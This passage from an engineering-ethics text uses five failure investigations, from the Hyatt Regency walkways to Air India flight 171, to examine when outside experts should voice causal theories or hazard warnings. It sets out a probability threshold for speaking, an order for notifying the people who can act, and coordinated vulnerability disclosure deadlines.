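The last ratio measures how far the evidence favours *A*. In the footbridge example, the photograph shows a loose cable on the north side. Suppose a loose cable is 95% likely if the anchorage failed first, and 90% likely if the deck fell for another reason and tore the cable free. The ratio is about 1.06, so the photograph barely helps the engineer decide which failed first. Suppose a laboratory then finds old corrosion across most of the broken anchorage, which is 80% likely if the anchorage failed first and 5% likely if the deck did. The ratio for this finding is 16. These numbers are invented, but outsiders usually have evidence like the photograph, while investigators usually have evidence like the laboratory finding.

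### The Hyatt Regency walkways, 1981

On 17 July 1981 two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, killing 114 people. The Kansas City Star hired an engineer, Wayne Lischka, to help its reporters. Four days after the collapse, the newspaper reported that the walkways had not been hung as the original design showed.

One walkway had hung directly below the other. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the ceiling through the beams of the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor walkway, and each walkway rested on nuts under its beams. The builders instead used two sets of shorter rods. One set hung the upper walkway from the ceiling, and the other hung the lower walkway from the beams of the upper one.

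Let *P* be the load that one walkway puts on one connection. In the original design, the nut under the fourth-floor beam carried *P*, because the rod carried the lower walkway's load directly to the ceiling. In the version that was built, that nut carried 2*P*. The rod above it carried 2*P* in both versions, so an engineer who checked only the rods would have missed the problem.

To find the change, Lischka needed evidence of the original arrangement and of the connection in the lobby. With both, any structural engineer could work out that the load on the connection had doubled, without knowing how many people had been on the walkways.

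The National Bureau of Standards, the federal laboratory that investigated, reported in 1982 that the collapse began at a fourth-floor connection and that the change had doubled the load there. It also found that even the original connection would have had only about 60% of the strength the city's building code required. Lischka had correctly identified the change, but a reader could easily have concluded that the original design was safe.

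His discovery also could not show who was to blame. The fabricator and the engineers disagreed about who had approved the change. After hearing evidence about what the structural engineers had reviewed, a Missouri administrative judge found two of them grossly negligent in 1985, and they lost their state licences.

### The I-35W bridge, 2007

The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis fell into the Mississippi on 1 August 2007, killing 13 people and injuring 145. Within a day, journalists and engineers had learned a great deal about it from public records. Inspectors had reported corrosion and fatigue cracks, which grow under repeated loading. The University of Minnesota had studied fatigue in the bridge in 2001. The federal bridge inventory listed it as "structurally deficient". Many early explanations therefore focused on corrosion and fatigue.

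In November 2008 the NTSB concluded instead that the bridge collapsed because some of its gusset plates, the flat sheets joining the steel beams of its main trusses, were too thin. At one set of joints the plates were half an inch thick, about half of what they should have been. The designers had made the mistake in the 1960s. Later work had added weight to the deck, and on the day of the collapse contractors had parked heavy machinery and piled sand and gravel above the weak joints. The NTSB found that corrosion and existing cracks had not caused or contributed to the collapse.

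The public records were accurate, but they mostly covered deterioration, which does not include a plate that was too thin when it was installed. Engineers also did not routinely include gusset plates when they recalculated how much load an old bridge could carry. The "structurally deficient" label was weak evidence too, because more than 70,000 other American bridges had it and were still standing.

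Several engineers pointed out early on that the bridge had no alternative path for the load if a main part of the truss failed. This correctly explained why a local failure could bring down the whole span, but it didn't identify which part had failed.

Photographs taken in 1999 and 2003 showed some of the critical gusset plates bowing, but nobody recognised what that meant. The NTSB did not announce a concern about the plates until a week after the collapse, when its investigators could compare the wreckage with the design plans. An outsider working from the inspection reports would have had little reason to examine the plates.

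### Toyota and unintended acceleration, 2010 to 2013

By early 2010 Toyota had recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Some drivers and safety campaigners also suspected the electronics. On 22 February ABC News broadcast a demonstration by David Gilbert, who taught automotive technology at Southern Illinois University. Gilbert introduced a fault into a Toyota's pedal wiring while a reporter was driving. The car surged forward, and its computer stored no fault code.

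Toyota and its consultants, Exponent, replied in March that Gilbert had cut into the insulation and connected the wires in a way that was very unlikely to happen on the road. They produced similar results in other manufacturers' cars. ABC had to admit that it had used a shot of a rev counter filmed in a parked car. A safety consultancy with clients suing Toyota had paid for some of Gilbert's work, and many viewers saw this undeclared funding as a weakness.

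The demonstration supported the claim that, with the right combination of faults, the car could accept a false pedal signal without recording an error. It did not show that this had happened to any driver.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked NASA to investigate. NASA's engineers had information that Gilbert lacked, including Toyota's source code. In February 2011 they reported that they had found no electronic cause for the large throttle openings that drivers described. They identified two ways the electronics could cause such an opening without leaving a fault code. The first was a particular pair of faults in the pedal sensors, but they saw no sign of this in warranty records. The second was a software failure that the car's monitoring system missed, but they could not find one. They warned that the lack of proof did not rule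 out such a failure.

Michael Barr, a software expert hired by the plaintiffs in an Oklahoma lawsuit, later spent months reading the source code in a secure room under a court's confidentiality order. The case concerned a 2005 Camry that crashed in 2007, killing a passenger and injuring the driver. In October 2013 Barr testified that an error in the car's memory could stop the software task that controlled the throttle, and that the safety systems might not catch it. He also testified that NASA had believed the main processor's memory could detect and correct errors, but that the memory in this car could not.

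The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million. Toyota disputed that its software was to blame and settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

Barr had far better evidence than Gilbert, but finding defects in the code did not prove that they caused the crash. The kind of failure he described would not have left a record in the car, so he had to argue from the driver's account, the skid marks and the defects that the software was the most likely cause. A civil jury can accept such an argument if it is more likely than not to be true. NHTSA still officially concluded that it knew of only the two mechanical causes, the mats and the sticking pedals.

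An engineer would have been right to call in 2010 for an independent review of the source code in Toyota's electronics, but claiming that the electronics had caused the crashes would have gone beyond what the public evidence could prove at the time, and arguably beyond what the source code proved later.

### Flint's water, 2015

In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began using the Flint River. The new supply did not contain the chemical that Detroit's utility added to limit corrosion in pipes. Residents complained about the water, and officials repeatedly told them it was safe.

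Marc Edwards, an environmental engineer at Virginia Tech who had earlier investigated lead in Washington's water, could test Flint's water without relying on the city's records. In August 2015 his team sent residents 300 sampling kits. US rules require action if a water system's 90th percentile for lead, the level that 90% of samples do not exceed, is above 15 parts per billion. In the team's early results in September, from 252 homes, the 90th percentile was 25 parts per billion.

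The state's environment department disputed the findings, citing official tests below the limit. But state officials had told the city to leave out two high samples. With those samples included, the official figure would also have been over the limit.

Worried residents may have been more likely to volunteer for the Virginia Tech team's sampling. But official sampling is supposed to concentrate on high-risk homes, such as those with lead pipes, and the team had not selected for them. Its sample should therefore have made the water look better than a proper official test would. The team also put plumbing materials in both cities' water and found that Flint's water took up much more lead, which supported their explanation.

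In late September a local paediatrician, Mona Hanna-Attisha, reported that more children had elevated levels of lead in their blood. The state acknowledged the problem within days, and Flint went back to Detroit's water in October. In March 2016 a task force appointed by the governor concluded that the state's environment department was primarily responsible, because it had misapplied the federal rules and had not required corrosion control.

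Flint is the strongest of the five cases for speaking early. Edwards's team could measure the hazard at people's taps, other laboratories could repeat the measurements, and the people at risk could act on the results at once. Fault took longer to establish because it depended on what officials had known and told one another.

### Air India flight 171, 2025

Flight 171 left Ahmedabad for London on 12 June 2025 and crashed about half a minute after take-off. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground.

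By the next day many commentators were attributing the crash to the wing flaps, which extend for take-off to give extra lift and did not seem to be out. *Did wing flaps or landing gear play a role in crash?* (Dawn, 2025) described this as the apparent consensus among aviation experts. One analyst stated flatly that the flaps were retracted. Marco Chan, a former pilot, said that wrongly set flaps would point to human error, but that the video's resolution was too low to confirm it. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, was similarly careful in *What led the Boeing 787 Dreamliner to crash in India* (Chappell and Rose, 2025). He said that the aircraft seemed unable to climb, suggested that the engines might not have been producing enough power, and warned that the flaps would be very hard to make out.

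A few days later, a clearer copy of one video changed some minds. Steve Scheibner, a pilot who analyses accidents on YouTube, had first suspected that a pilot had raised the flaps instead of the landing gear. In the clearer copy he saw a small grey dot beneath the aircraft and took it to be the ram air turbine, a small propeller that drops into the airflow to supply emergency power, for example when both engines fail. Business Today (2025) reported that he now thought both engines had failed.

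Ask the Pilot's *Thoughts and Theories on the Air India Disaster* also gave evidence for a loss of thrust, including a report that a pilot had mentioned losing power in a mayday call, but noted that the footage was grainy. The AAIB's later summary of the radio traffic includes the mayday call, but no mention of power and no answer when the controller asked for the call sign.

AAIB published its preliminary report a month after the crash. The flap handle was at 5 degrees, a normal setting for take-off, and the flight recorder confirmed it. Airport cameras had recorded the ram air turbine extending just after lift-off, and showed no significant bird activity. Samples from the trucks and tanks that had supplied the fuel were satisfactory. The recorder showed this sequence:

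| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:08:39 | The aircraft lifts off |
| About 08:08:42 | It reaches 180 knots; immediately afterwards both fuel switches move to CUTOFF, one second apart |
| About 08:08:47 | The ram air turbine begins to supply hydraulic power |
| About 08:08:52 | The switch for engine 1 returns to RUN |
| 08:08:56 | The switch for engine 2 returns to RUN |
| About 08:09:05 | A pilot makes the mayday call |
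| 08:09:11 | The recording stops |

The flap theory was wrong, and the people who inferred a double loss of thrust were right. Bayes' theorem explains why the grey dot was so useful. The turbine would very probably extend if both engines lost power, and would probably stay retracted if only the flaps were at fault. But it would extend whether the engines had lost power because of bad fuel, a computer fault or a switch, so the video could not show which of these was the cause.

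The preliminary report did not establish why the switches moved. In the cockpit recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he did not. AAIB paraphrased this exchange without identifying the speakers or publishing the surrounding conversation. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the recording indicated the captain had turned off the fuel. AAIB condemned "selective and unverified reporting" (Deccan Chronicle, *AAIB Rejects WSJ Report on AI Crash, Says Probe Still On*). The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called recent media reports "premature and speculative" (The Week, *Reports on AI plane crash premature fully support AAIB probe NTSB*, 2025). India's Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) told parliament that the preliminary report contained no conclusion.

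Those objections were fair criticism of commentators who treated the exchange as proof of what the captain did. But AAIB had made speculation more likely by releasing one ambiguous fragment of the conversation. The investigation continues to draw criticism from both directions. According to The Wire, the Federation of Indian Pilots asked investigators to examine the aircraft's computer systems and not focus only on a theory of pilot suicide. In September 2026 the Foundation for Aviation Safety accused AAIB of a lack of transparency (*International aviation watchdog highly critical of AAIB*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

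Even an official statement can mislead if a journalist attaches it to the wrong aircraft. In July 2026 a minister told parliament that tests of a 787 fuel switch had found nothing abnormal. IANS's *Air India Crash* (2026) and Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026) reported this as a finding about the aircraft that crashed. But The New Indian Express's *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026) said the regulator had ordered the tests after a pilot reported a problem on a flight from London to Bengaluru in February 2026. That account is more likely to be right, because IANS itself described the tests as airworthiness checks that followed a grounding in February. An engineer who relied on the headlines would have ruled out a possible cause of the crash because of tests on another aircraft's switch.

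In its interim statement of June 2026, the AAIB urged people not to speculate and reminded them that its purpose was not to assign blame. On 18 November the government's lawyer told India's Supreme Court that the investigation was at its "fag end" (Deccan Chronicle, *Ahmedabad Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court*, 2026), and the government asked for another two to three weeks (Mehta, *Air India AI 171 Crash*). In early December 2026 the preliminary report was therefore still the fullest official account, and it gives no cause for the crash.

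### How often are early explanations right?

These five cases cannot be used to answer that question. All of them are famous, and two are famous partly because an outsider was right. People are more likely to remember Lischka and Edwards than an engineer who gave a local newspaper a wrong explanation for a collapse that nobody studied again.

There appears to be no systematic study comparing experts' early explanations of engineering failures with the official findings. A researcher could take every major accident in a given period, collect all the expert comments from the first week, and sort them by type before reading the final reports. The sorting would need to separate "the flaps look retracted" from "the flaps may be retracted, but the video is too poor to tell", since only the first was wrong.

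The nearest well-known evidence comes from political forecasting. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on tens of thousands of forecasts by 284 experts. Many of the experts did little better than simple rules, and those the media consulted most tended to be less accurate. The result may not apply to engineers explaining a collapse, who have firmer theories than people forecasting elections, but it is still a reason not to treat frequent media appearances as a sign of accuracy.

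### A test for rival explanations

Before offering a causal hypothesis, an outsider can take a few minutes to do the following:

1. List the explanations that fit what is publicly known, including at least one that the engineer finds unlikely.
2. Write down what each predicts that the others do not.
3. Name the missing record that would decide between them.

Applied to flight 171 after the preliminary report, the test gives something like this:

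| Explanation | What it predicts | Record that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly set flaps | Flaps out of position, engines still producing power | Flight recorder; it has ruled this out |
| Contaminated fuel | Engines lose power before any switch moves | Flight recorder and fuel samples; the recorded sequence counts strongly against this |
| A pilot moved the switches deliberately or by mistake | Sounds of the switches moving, and conversation or actions that fit | The full cockpit recording, with analysis of its sounds |
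| The switches slipped because their locks had failed | Worn or disengaged locks, and something that jolted both switches | Laboratory examination of the switches from the wreckage |
| An electrical or computer fault cut off the fuel | Other electrical faults just before the cutoff, and no sound of a switch | The full flight recorder data and the cockpit recording |

The first two rows show why the test is worth repeating when new evidence appears. Both explanations were reasonable to mention on 13 June, but by mid-July anyone still promoting the flap theory had stopped checking it against the new evidence.

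An engineer who cannot think of a record that would decide between two explanations probably doesn't understand them well enough to favour one in public. If they can name the record but have not seen it, they can say so to the reporter. For flight 171, the most important record is the full cockpit recording, which outsiders will probably never hear. The AAIB told the Supreme Court in July 2026 that the law absolutely prohibits its release to the public or to any outside committee, according to The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash* (2026).

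## Deciding whether to speak before the findings

An outside engineer can compare rival explanations to see what the evidence supports, but still has to decide whether to say it now or wait for the official findings. People may go on using a dangerous product until those findings are published.

### The case for waiting

The simplest reason to wait is that early explanations can be wrong, as the flap theory of flight 171 was. This is a strong reason to withhold a causal hypothesis, which investigators will be able to test properly later, but a weaker reason to withhold a statement that stays within its evidence. An engineer who points out a crack in a photograph and asks for an inspection was not wrong if the anchorage turns out to be strong enough, though the owner may have paid for an inspection it did not need.

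Wrong explanations also hurt people. After an air crash, commentators often discuss the pilots, who may be dead and unable to answer. In *Speculation*, Beatty (2015) explains why the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit he led, refuses to say what it thinks happened in an accident until the investigation ends. He describes the guesswork after Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in March 2014 as "an endless torment" for the families. The foundation will still explain runway lighting or how an investigation works, and it refers reporters to other experts.

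Waiting for the findings is a good policy for causal hypotheses, but it gives no guidance to an engineer who has noticed a hazard. The wait can also be endless, because investigators may never find the cause. Malaysia's investigators published their final report on flight 370 in 2018 and could not determine why the plane was lost. An engineer can do less damage to reputations by discussing parts instead of people, but if one firm designed a bridge, everyone in the trade will know whose anchorage the engineer means.

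Public theories may also put pressure on investigators. In March 2015 a Germanwings airliner crashed in the French Alps, and within 48 hours a prosecutor announced that the co-pilot had crashed it deliberately. An opinion piece in FlightGlobal argued that the resulting speculation put "intolerable pressure" on France's accident investigators to support what the media thought they knew. The investigators reached the same conclusion as the prosecutor a year later, so the case does not show that pressure led them to a wrong finding. In India, *Final report on Ahmedabad plane crash will be ready* (Lalitha, 2026) cites an unnamed source who blamed the delay in the final report on flight 171 on heavy criticism of the preliminary one. But DW reported that critics had condemned the preliminary report partly for giving too little information. If their criticism leads to a fuller final report, some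 delay may be worth it.

Speaking before the findings can influence what witnesses remember. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car crash, then asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" or "hit" each other. A week later, 16 of the 50 students who were asked about cars that "smashed" remembered seeing broken glass, compared with 7 of the 50 who were asked about cars that "hit". The film showed no broken glass. A witness who hears an expert on television describe a cable snapping could plausibly come to remember seeing it snap. The risk is smaller when investigators interview witnesses early or have a flight recorder. Publicity can also prompt witnesses to come forward.

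Finally, an engineer who has to retract a claim may find that people ignore the next one, even if it is right. A cautious statement is easier to correct. Steve Scheibner, who said only that he suspected the flaps on flight 171, had less to take back than the analyst who stated as fact that they were retracted.

### Can early theories bias investigators?

The most relevant evidence comes from experiments on workplace accidents. MacLean (2010), in *Investigating Industrial Investigators*, gave students and 39 professional investigators a simulated accident involving a worker and a tyre. Each participant first read a safety report indicating that either the worker or the tyre had an unsafe history. They then read an account of the accident, designed to implicate the worker and the tyre equally, and divided 100% of the cause between the worker, the tyre and anything else.

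Students who had read about an unsafe worker assigned 58% of the cause to the worker and 32% to the tyre. Those who had read about an unsafe tyre assigned 43% to the worker and 48% to the tyre. Similarly, the professionals who had read about the worker blamed the worker far more than the tyre, while those who had read about the tyre divided the cause about evenly.

Participants then received two more pieces of evidence, one against the worker and one against the tyre. The students tended to see both as supporting whatever they already thought. Among the professionals, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant, and on average they assigned 51% of the cause to the worker and 28% to the tyre.

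MacLean also gave some participants a short lesson on tunnel vision, the habit of looking for evidence that fits a favoured explanation. Professionals who took it showed no significant bias, though one of the groups compared had only six people. The lesson worked less well for students, as those who had read about an unsafe tyre overcorrected and blamed the worker.

MacLean also describes a study in which researchers asked five fingerprint experts to re-examine prints that each had previously judged to match. The researchers told them the prints came from a case in which the police had identified the wrong person. Three experts now said the prints did not match, and a fourth could not decide.

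None of these experiments tested news coverage. A worker's safety record is some evidence of what the worker did, so it may be reasonable to give it a little weight, but a stranger's theory on television usually deserves none. An NTSB team has laboratories, recorders and a year or more to discover its mistakes, so a single engineer's comment will probably have little effect on its investigation. Early theories are more likely to matter when the evidence is ambiguous or when investigators are still choosing what to examine.

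An outsider should be especially careful with theories that blame a pilot, driver or worker. *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators* (MacLean and Dror, 2023) found that professional investigators were more inclined than students to blame a person instead of the circumstances, and wrongly believed they were objective. Public speculation about human error could reinforce a bias that investigators already have.

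### The case for speaking

The strongest reason to speak early is that other people may still be in danger. Plane & Pilot's *Going Direct* defends pilots who discuss a crash before the findings, because they have to judge whether they face the same risk on their next flight. It adds that much more data is now available immediately after an accident, but warns against reckless theories and naming victims too soon.

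Investigators can issue urgent safety recommendations at any time, so an outsider who warns of a danger they already know about adds little. But the outsider may know of a danger that they don't. If a footbridge collapses and a passer-by photographs a cracked anchorage on another footbridge, the team examining the wreckage may never see the picture.

Slow inquiries make this problem worse. The flight 171 investigation was still unfinished after 17 months, when the Indian government opposed a request for a separate inquiry, according to Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026). A long investigation may just be thorough, and impatience doesn't justify offering a theory. The delay matters mainly when people are still exposed to a hazard nobody has dealt with.

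Makers also have information that outsiders lack, and can choose which parts to release. Fortune (2018) reported that Tesla blamed the driver, Walter Huang, for the 2018 Model X crash in California, in a statement issued after his family had hired a law firm. Nearly two years later, the NTSB found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane because of its limitations, and that Huang had not responded, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. It found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers' attention had also contributed. Tesla's early statement had therefore left out the company's own part in the crash.

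An outsider can often do more good by asking about a gap in the maker's account than by trying to fill it. In April 2018, an outsider could not have explained why the car steered towards the barrier, and a rival guess would not have helped. But any engineer could have pointed out that a driver's inattention would not explain it.

The last argument is that if careful engineers stay silent, reporters will quote careless ones. Hours after flight 171 crashed, an aviation expert told an international news organisation that they could say only that it was too early to speculate. The organisation apparently decided against the interview, according to Ground News' *Speculation About the Cause of Air India Crash Is Rife*. The journalist Negroni, who has written a book on air crashes, argues that victims are best served by a thorough investigation and an informed, sceptical press. Reporters need to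 hear from people who understand aircraft if they are to be informed.

Public speculation about a failure is a good reason for a qualified engineer to explain how the product works and what evidence is missing. It does not justify adding their own guess about the cause, because readers will give more weight to an expert's guess, and it may still be wrong.

### How much evidence is enough?

These arguments do not determine how strong the evidence for a warning has to be. Philosophers of science have studied a similar question under the name "inductive risk", the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

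Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on "how serious a mistake would be". We should want to be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison, but we can accept with less evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

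One objection is that scientists could report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability also accepts a hypothesis, namely that the probability is correct. His reply does not fully answer the objection, because a small error in a probability usually does less harm than a false statement that a drug is safe. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends its conclusion for experts who advise policy makers.

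Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, considers a related objection, that the people who use scientific results should be the ones to weigh the consequences of error. She replies that because scientists have authority, people believe what they affirm and act on it, so scientists share responsibility for foreseeable harm if it proves false. This applies at least as strongly to an engineer talking to a reporter, because the engineer may say there is "perhaps one chance in five" that the bridge is unsafe and the headline may leave out the odds.

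Douglas also explains the trade-off between false positives, such as a warning about a sound bridge, and false negatives, such as silence about a dangerous one. With the same evidence, demanding more certainty reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Only a better test can reduce both, so an engineer should check a claim before arguing about how much certainty to demand.

However, the seriousness of a danger is not evidence that it exists. A collapse would be terrible whether or not the crack is deep. Douglas agrees with the philosopher Carl Hempel, who introduced the term inductive risk, that values affect only how much evidence we should demand before acting on a hypothesis, not how likely it is to be true.

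### A threshold for speaking

An engineer can turn this idea into a rule for hazard warnings. Let

- *p* be the probability that the hazard is real
- *L* be the harm at stake before the findings, if it is real and the engineer says nothing
- *a* be the added chance that speaking publicly prevents that harm
- *C* be the cost of a false alarm

*L* is an average, because even a badly cracked anchorage may hold until the investigation ends. The term *a* includes only what a public statement adds, so it is small if a private call to the owner would work just as well.

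| | The hazard is real (probability *p*) | There is no hazard (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | *L* | 0 |
| Speak publicly | (1 − *a*)*L* | *C* |

The expected cost of silence is *pL*. The expected cost of speaking is *p*(1 − *a*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*C*. Speaking therefore costs less on average when

*paL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *aL*)

This is the same comparison of benefit and harm that applied to famous engineers, with the benefit *B* now equal to *aL*.

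Suppose an engineer suspects a fault in a type of aircraft that is still flying, and that *C* = 2, *L* = 100 and *a* = 0.1. These numbers are illustrative and the units are arbitrary. The threshold is 2 / (2 + 10), or about 0.17. The engineer should speak if the chance of a fault is above about one in six, even though a warning given near that threshold would usually be a false alarm.

Now suppose the regulator has already grounded the fleet. A public warning can still help, for example if the regulator might let the aircraft fly again before anyone checks the suspect part, but *a* falls to perhaps 0.01. The threshold rises to 2 / (2 + 1), or about 0.67. The evidence about the fault is the same, but the engineer now needs to be much surer that the fault is real before speaking.

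| Illustrative case | *C* | *L* | *a* | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft are still flying | 2 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| They are still flying, and a longer inquiry doubles the harm at stake | 2 | 200 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| The regulator has grounded the fleet | 2 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| They are still flying, and the warning also accuses the designer | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| No similar aircraft exists | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.00 |

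In the last case, no probability is high enough, because nobody is left to protect. An engineer might still want to discuss the cause to help the public understand it, but cannot defend doing so as a warning.

The rule also shows why a short delay is usually worthwhile. Suppose *p* is 0.25, above the first threshold, and the harm is spread evenly over a year. Waiting one day adds an expected harm of 0.25 × 0.1 × 100 / 365, or about 0.007. If a day's checking would certainly expose a false alarm, it avoids an expected harm of 0.75 × 2, or 1.5. A much less reliable check would still be worth a day. The answer changes if the danger is immediate, as when a crowd will cross a cracked bridge that evening.

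### Why blame raises the threshold

Suppose the engineer adds that the designer was negligent. If the aircraft has no fault, the designer now suffers as well as the maker and the passengers, so *C* rises from 2 to 10 in the table and the threshold rises from 0.17 to 0.50. But *a* stays the same, because a regulator needs to know which part to inspect and why, not whether its designer was careless.

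An angry accusation may get more attention than a calm warning, but the extra attention raises *a* only if the people who can act had not already heard the warning. The accusation may also lead the maker to hand the matter to its lawyers instead of its engineers.

Even the higher threshold is too low for accusations. The fault may be real but the designer blameless, perhaps because a supplier changed the material. The formula does not count the harm an accusation does to a blameless designer. If adding the accusation prevents no extra harm, the engineer does better to leave it out, however likely the fault is.

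### What the rule leaves out

The hardest number to estimate is *p*. Without design data, an outsider may be unable to say whether a fault has a 5% or a 45% chance of being real. If both figures seem equally likely, the average is 25%, which is above the first threshold. But "equally likely" may also be a guess, as Rudner's reply about probabilities suggests. An engineer whose range includes the threshold should try to find the record that would narrow it, and should not treat the formula's result as final.

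Passengers bear the risk if the engineer stays silent, while a false alarm harms the maker, its staff and its customers. The engineer may gain attention or lose work in either case, but the formula includes neither. The person making the statement also chooses the values, so a competitor can easily persuade itself that *C* is small.

True warnings have costs too, because people who can no longer use a dangerous footbridge still have to cross the road. Let *K* be the cost of a warning when the hazard is real. The benefit falls from *aL* to *aL* − *K*, and the threshold becomes

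*p* > *C* / (*C* + *aL* − *K*)

as long as *aL* is greater than *K*. With the original numbers and *K* = 4, the threshold rises from 0.17 to 0.25. If *K* is at least as large as *aL*, the engineer should not issue the warning publicly even if it is certainly true, and should look for a way to reduce the danger that causes less disruption.

Some people reject weighing benefits against harms when it comes to blame. The philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism, which judges actions by their total benefits and harms, does not take seriously the distinction between persons. On this view, an engineer who falsely accuses a designer of negligence wrongs the designer, even if the accusation makes a thousand passengers safer. The objection is convincing for accusations, which engineers can nearly always leave out. It is less convincing for warnings about a part, even when everyone knows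 who designed it. The designer has a strong claim not to be called negligent without evidence, but a much weaker claim that passengers should keep flying with a suspect part to protect the designer's reputation.

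## Whom to tell first and how to word the statement

A public warning needs stronger evidence when a private call would prevent the harm just as well. An engineer worried about a product still in use should therefore first find out who can inspect it, restrict its use or take it out of service.

### The order of notification

Codes of ethics do not specify how long to wait for each reply. The times below are suggestions for an engineer who has good but inconclusive evidence of a hazard.

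| Whom to tell | What they can do | How long to allow | When to skip them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer or maker | Check the calculations, correct a misreading, identify other products with the same feature | One working day if people are using the product, about 30 days if nobody is | The firm has closed, or has a record of suppressing such reports |
| Owner, operator or client | Inspect, restrict or close the product | Hours for a visible defect, two weeks for a doubt about the design | The owner has already taken the product out of use |
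| Regulator, or the investigator after a failure | Order inspections, ground a fleet, demand records | A day for a serious hazard, 30 days otherwise | The body has no authority over the product |
| Professional body | Examine a member's conduct, alert other engineers to a common weakness | Months | The hazard is urgent, or there is no evidence of misconduct or of a wider problem |
| The public | Avoid the product, put pressure on an owner who has ignored a warning | Not applicable | The owner has dealt with the hazard and nobody else has a similar product |

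This order suits an engineer who doubts a design not yet in use, because the designer can often settle the matter by producing a calculation. It works much less well when an anchorage has cracked above a busy road, because the designer cannot close the bridge and may have retired years ago. In that case the engineer should call the owner and the regulator within the same hour and send the designer a copy. If pieces of the bridge are falling, the engineer should call the emergency services, who can block the path within minutes, and should warn anyone about to cross.

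A causal hypothesis about a failure should go to the investigators, since the maker may be a party and unable to discuss it.

An engineer may skip telling the maker first if the maker is likely to suppress the report, but should have evidence for that belief. Suing or dismissing the last person who raised the problem counts as evidence, but taking a week to reply does not. Even with such evidence, the engineer can send the maker a copy when reporting to the regulator, since the maker may point out a mistake.

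Private notice also has little purpose when the matter is already public. The researchers who complained that xAI had published no system card for Grok 4 did not need to tell xAI first, because the company already knew.

Professional bodies are slow, but they can share lessons that apply beyond one product. CROSS, a confidential reporting scheme for structural engineers that began in Britain, publishes anonymised accounts of safety problems so that other engineers can check for similar ones, but it does not handle emergencies.

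The engineer should telephone first and then write, so that there is a dated record. For the footbridge, the message might read:

> This morning I photographed a crack about 20 cm long in the east anchorage of your Mill Lane footbridge (attached). I am a structural engineer but have not seen the drawings. If the crack is deep, the anchorage could fail. Please have someone inspect it today, and keep people off the bridge until then. I have sent this to the state transport department. I will ring you at noon tomorrow. If nobody has inspected the anchorage or explained why it is safe, I will publish the photograph.

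The message to the owner contains a location, a reason, a request and a deadline. The engineer should not ask for a fee or offer services in it, because seeking payment while threatening publicity looks like extortion.

### How software researchers use deadlines

Security researchers have argued for decades about how long to keep a flaw private. Their usual answer is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately and publishes it once it is fixed or a set deadline passes. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out the steps. The center helps researchers and software makers deal with each other.

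1. A researcher finds a flaw.
2. The researcher reports it to the maker, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
3. The maker checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is.
4. The maker develops and tests a fix, and the researcher may confirm that it works.
5. The researcher, maker or coordinator publishes the flaw and the fix.
6. Users install the fix.

If the maker stops replying at any stage, some researchers warn it and then publish, while others ask CERT/CC to help reach it (CERT/CC, *An Overview of the Coordination Process*). Researchers can also report to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which stopped using CERT/CC's reporting platform in September 2026 and now runs its own (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*).

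Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing an industry standard. It tells makers its plans in advance and publishes their statements even when they disagree with its assessment.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, changed its disclosure rule on 13 November 2026. It had allowed 90 days for a fix, then usually waited another 30 for users to install the fix before publishing the details. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would now publish 90 days after the report in every ordinary case, and would shorten that period in two steps.

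| Organisation | Normal deadline | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Probably sooner |
| Project Zero, now | 90 days | 7 days |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 days | 7 days |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 days | 7 days |
| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 7 days |

The last row comes from Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The company also aims to go to an outside coordinator if a maker has not answered after 15 days.

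Project Zero and Anthropic shortened their deadlines because of AI. Several people are now more likely to find the same flaw, so it is less likely to stay secret for 90 days. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately.

### Why a deadline stops the maker burying a report

A fixed deadline for publication addresses the usual objection to private notice, which is that it lets the maker do nothing. If a critic instead promises to stay silent until the maker has fixed the problem, the maker can delay publication indefinitely by not replying. With a deadline, the critic publishes on the set date unless someone acts to change it. The maker can still influence what the critic publishes, but only by fixing the problem or showing that there isn't one.

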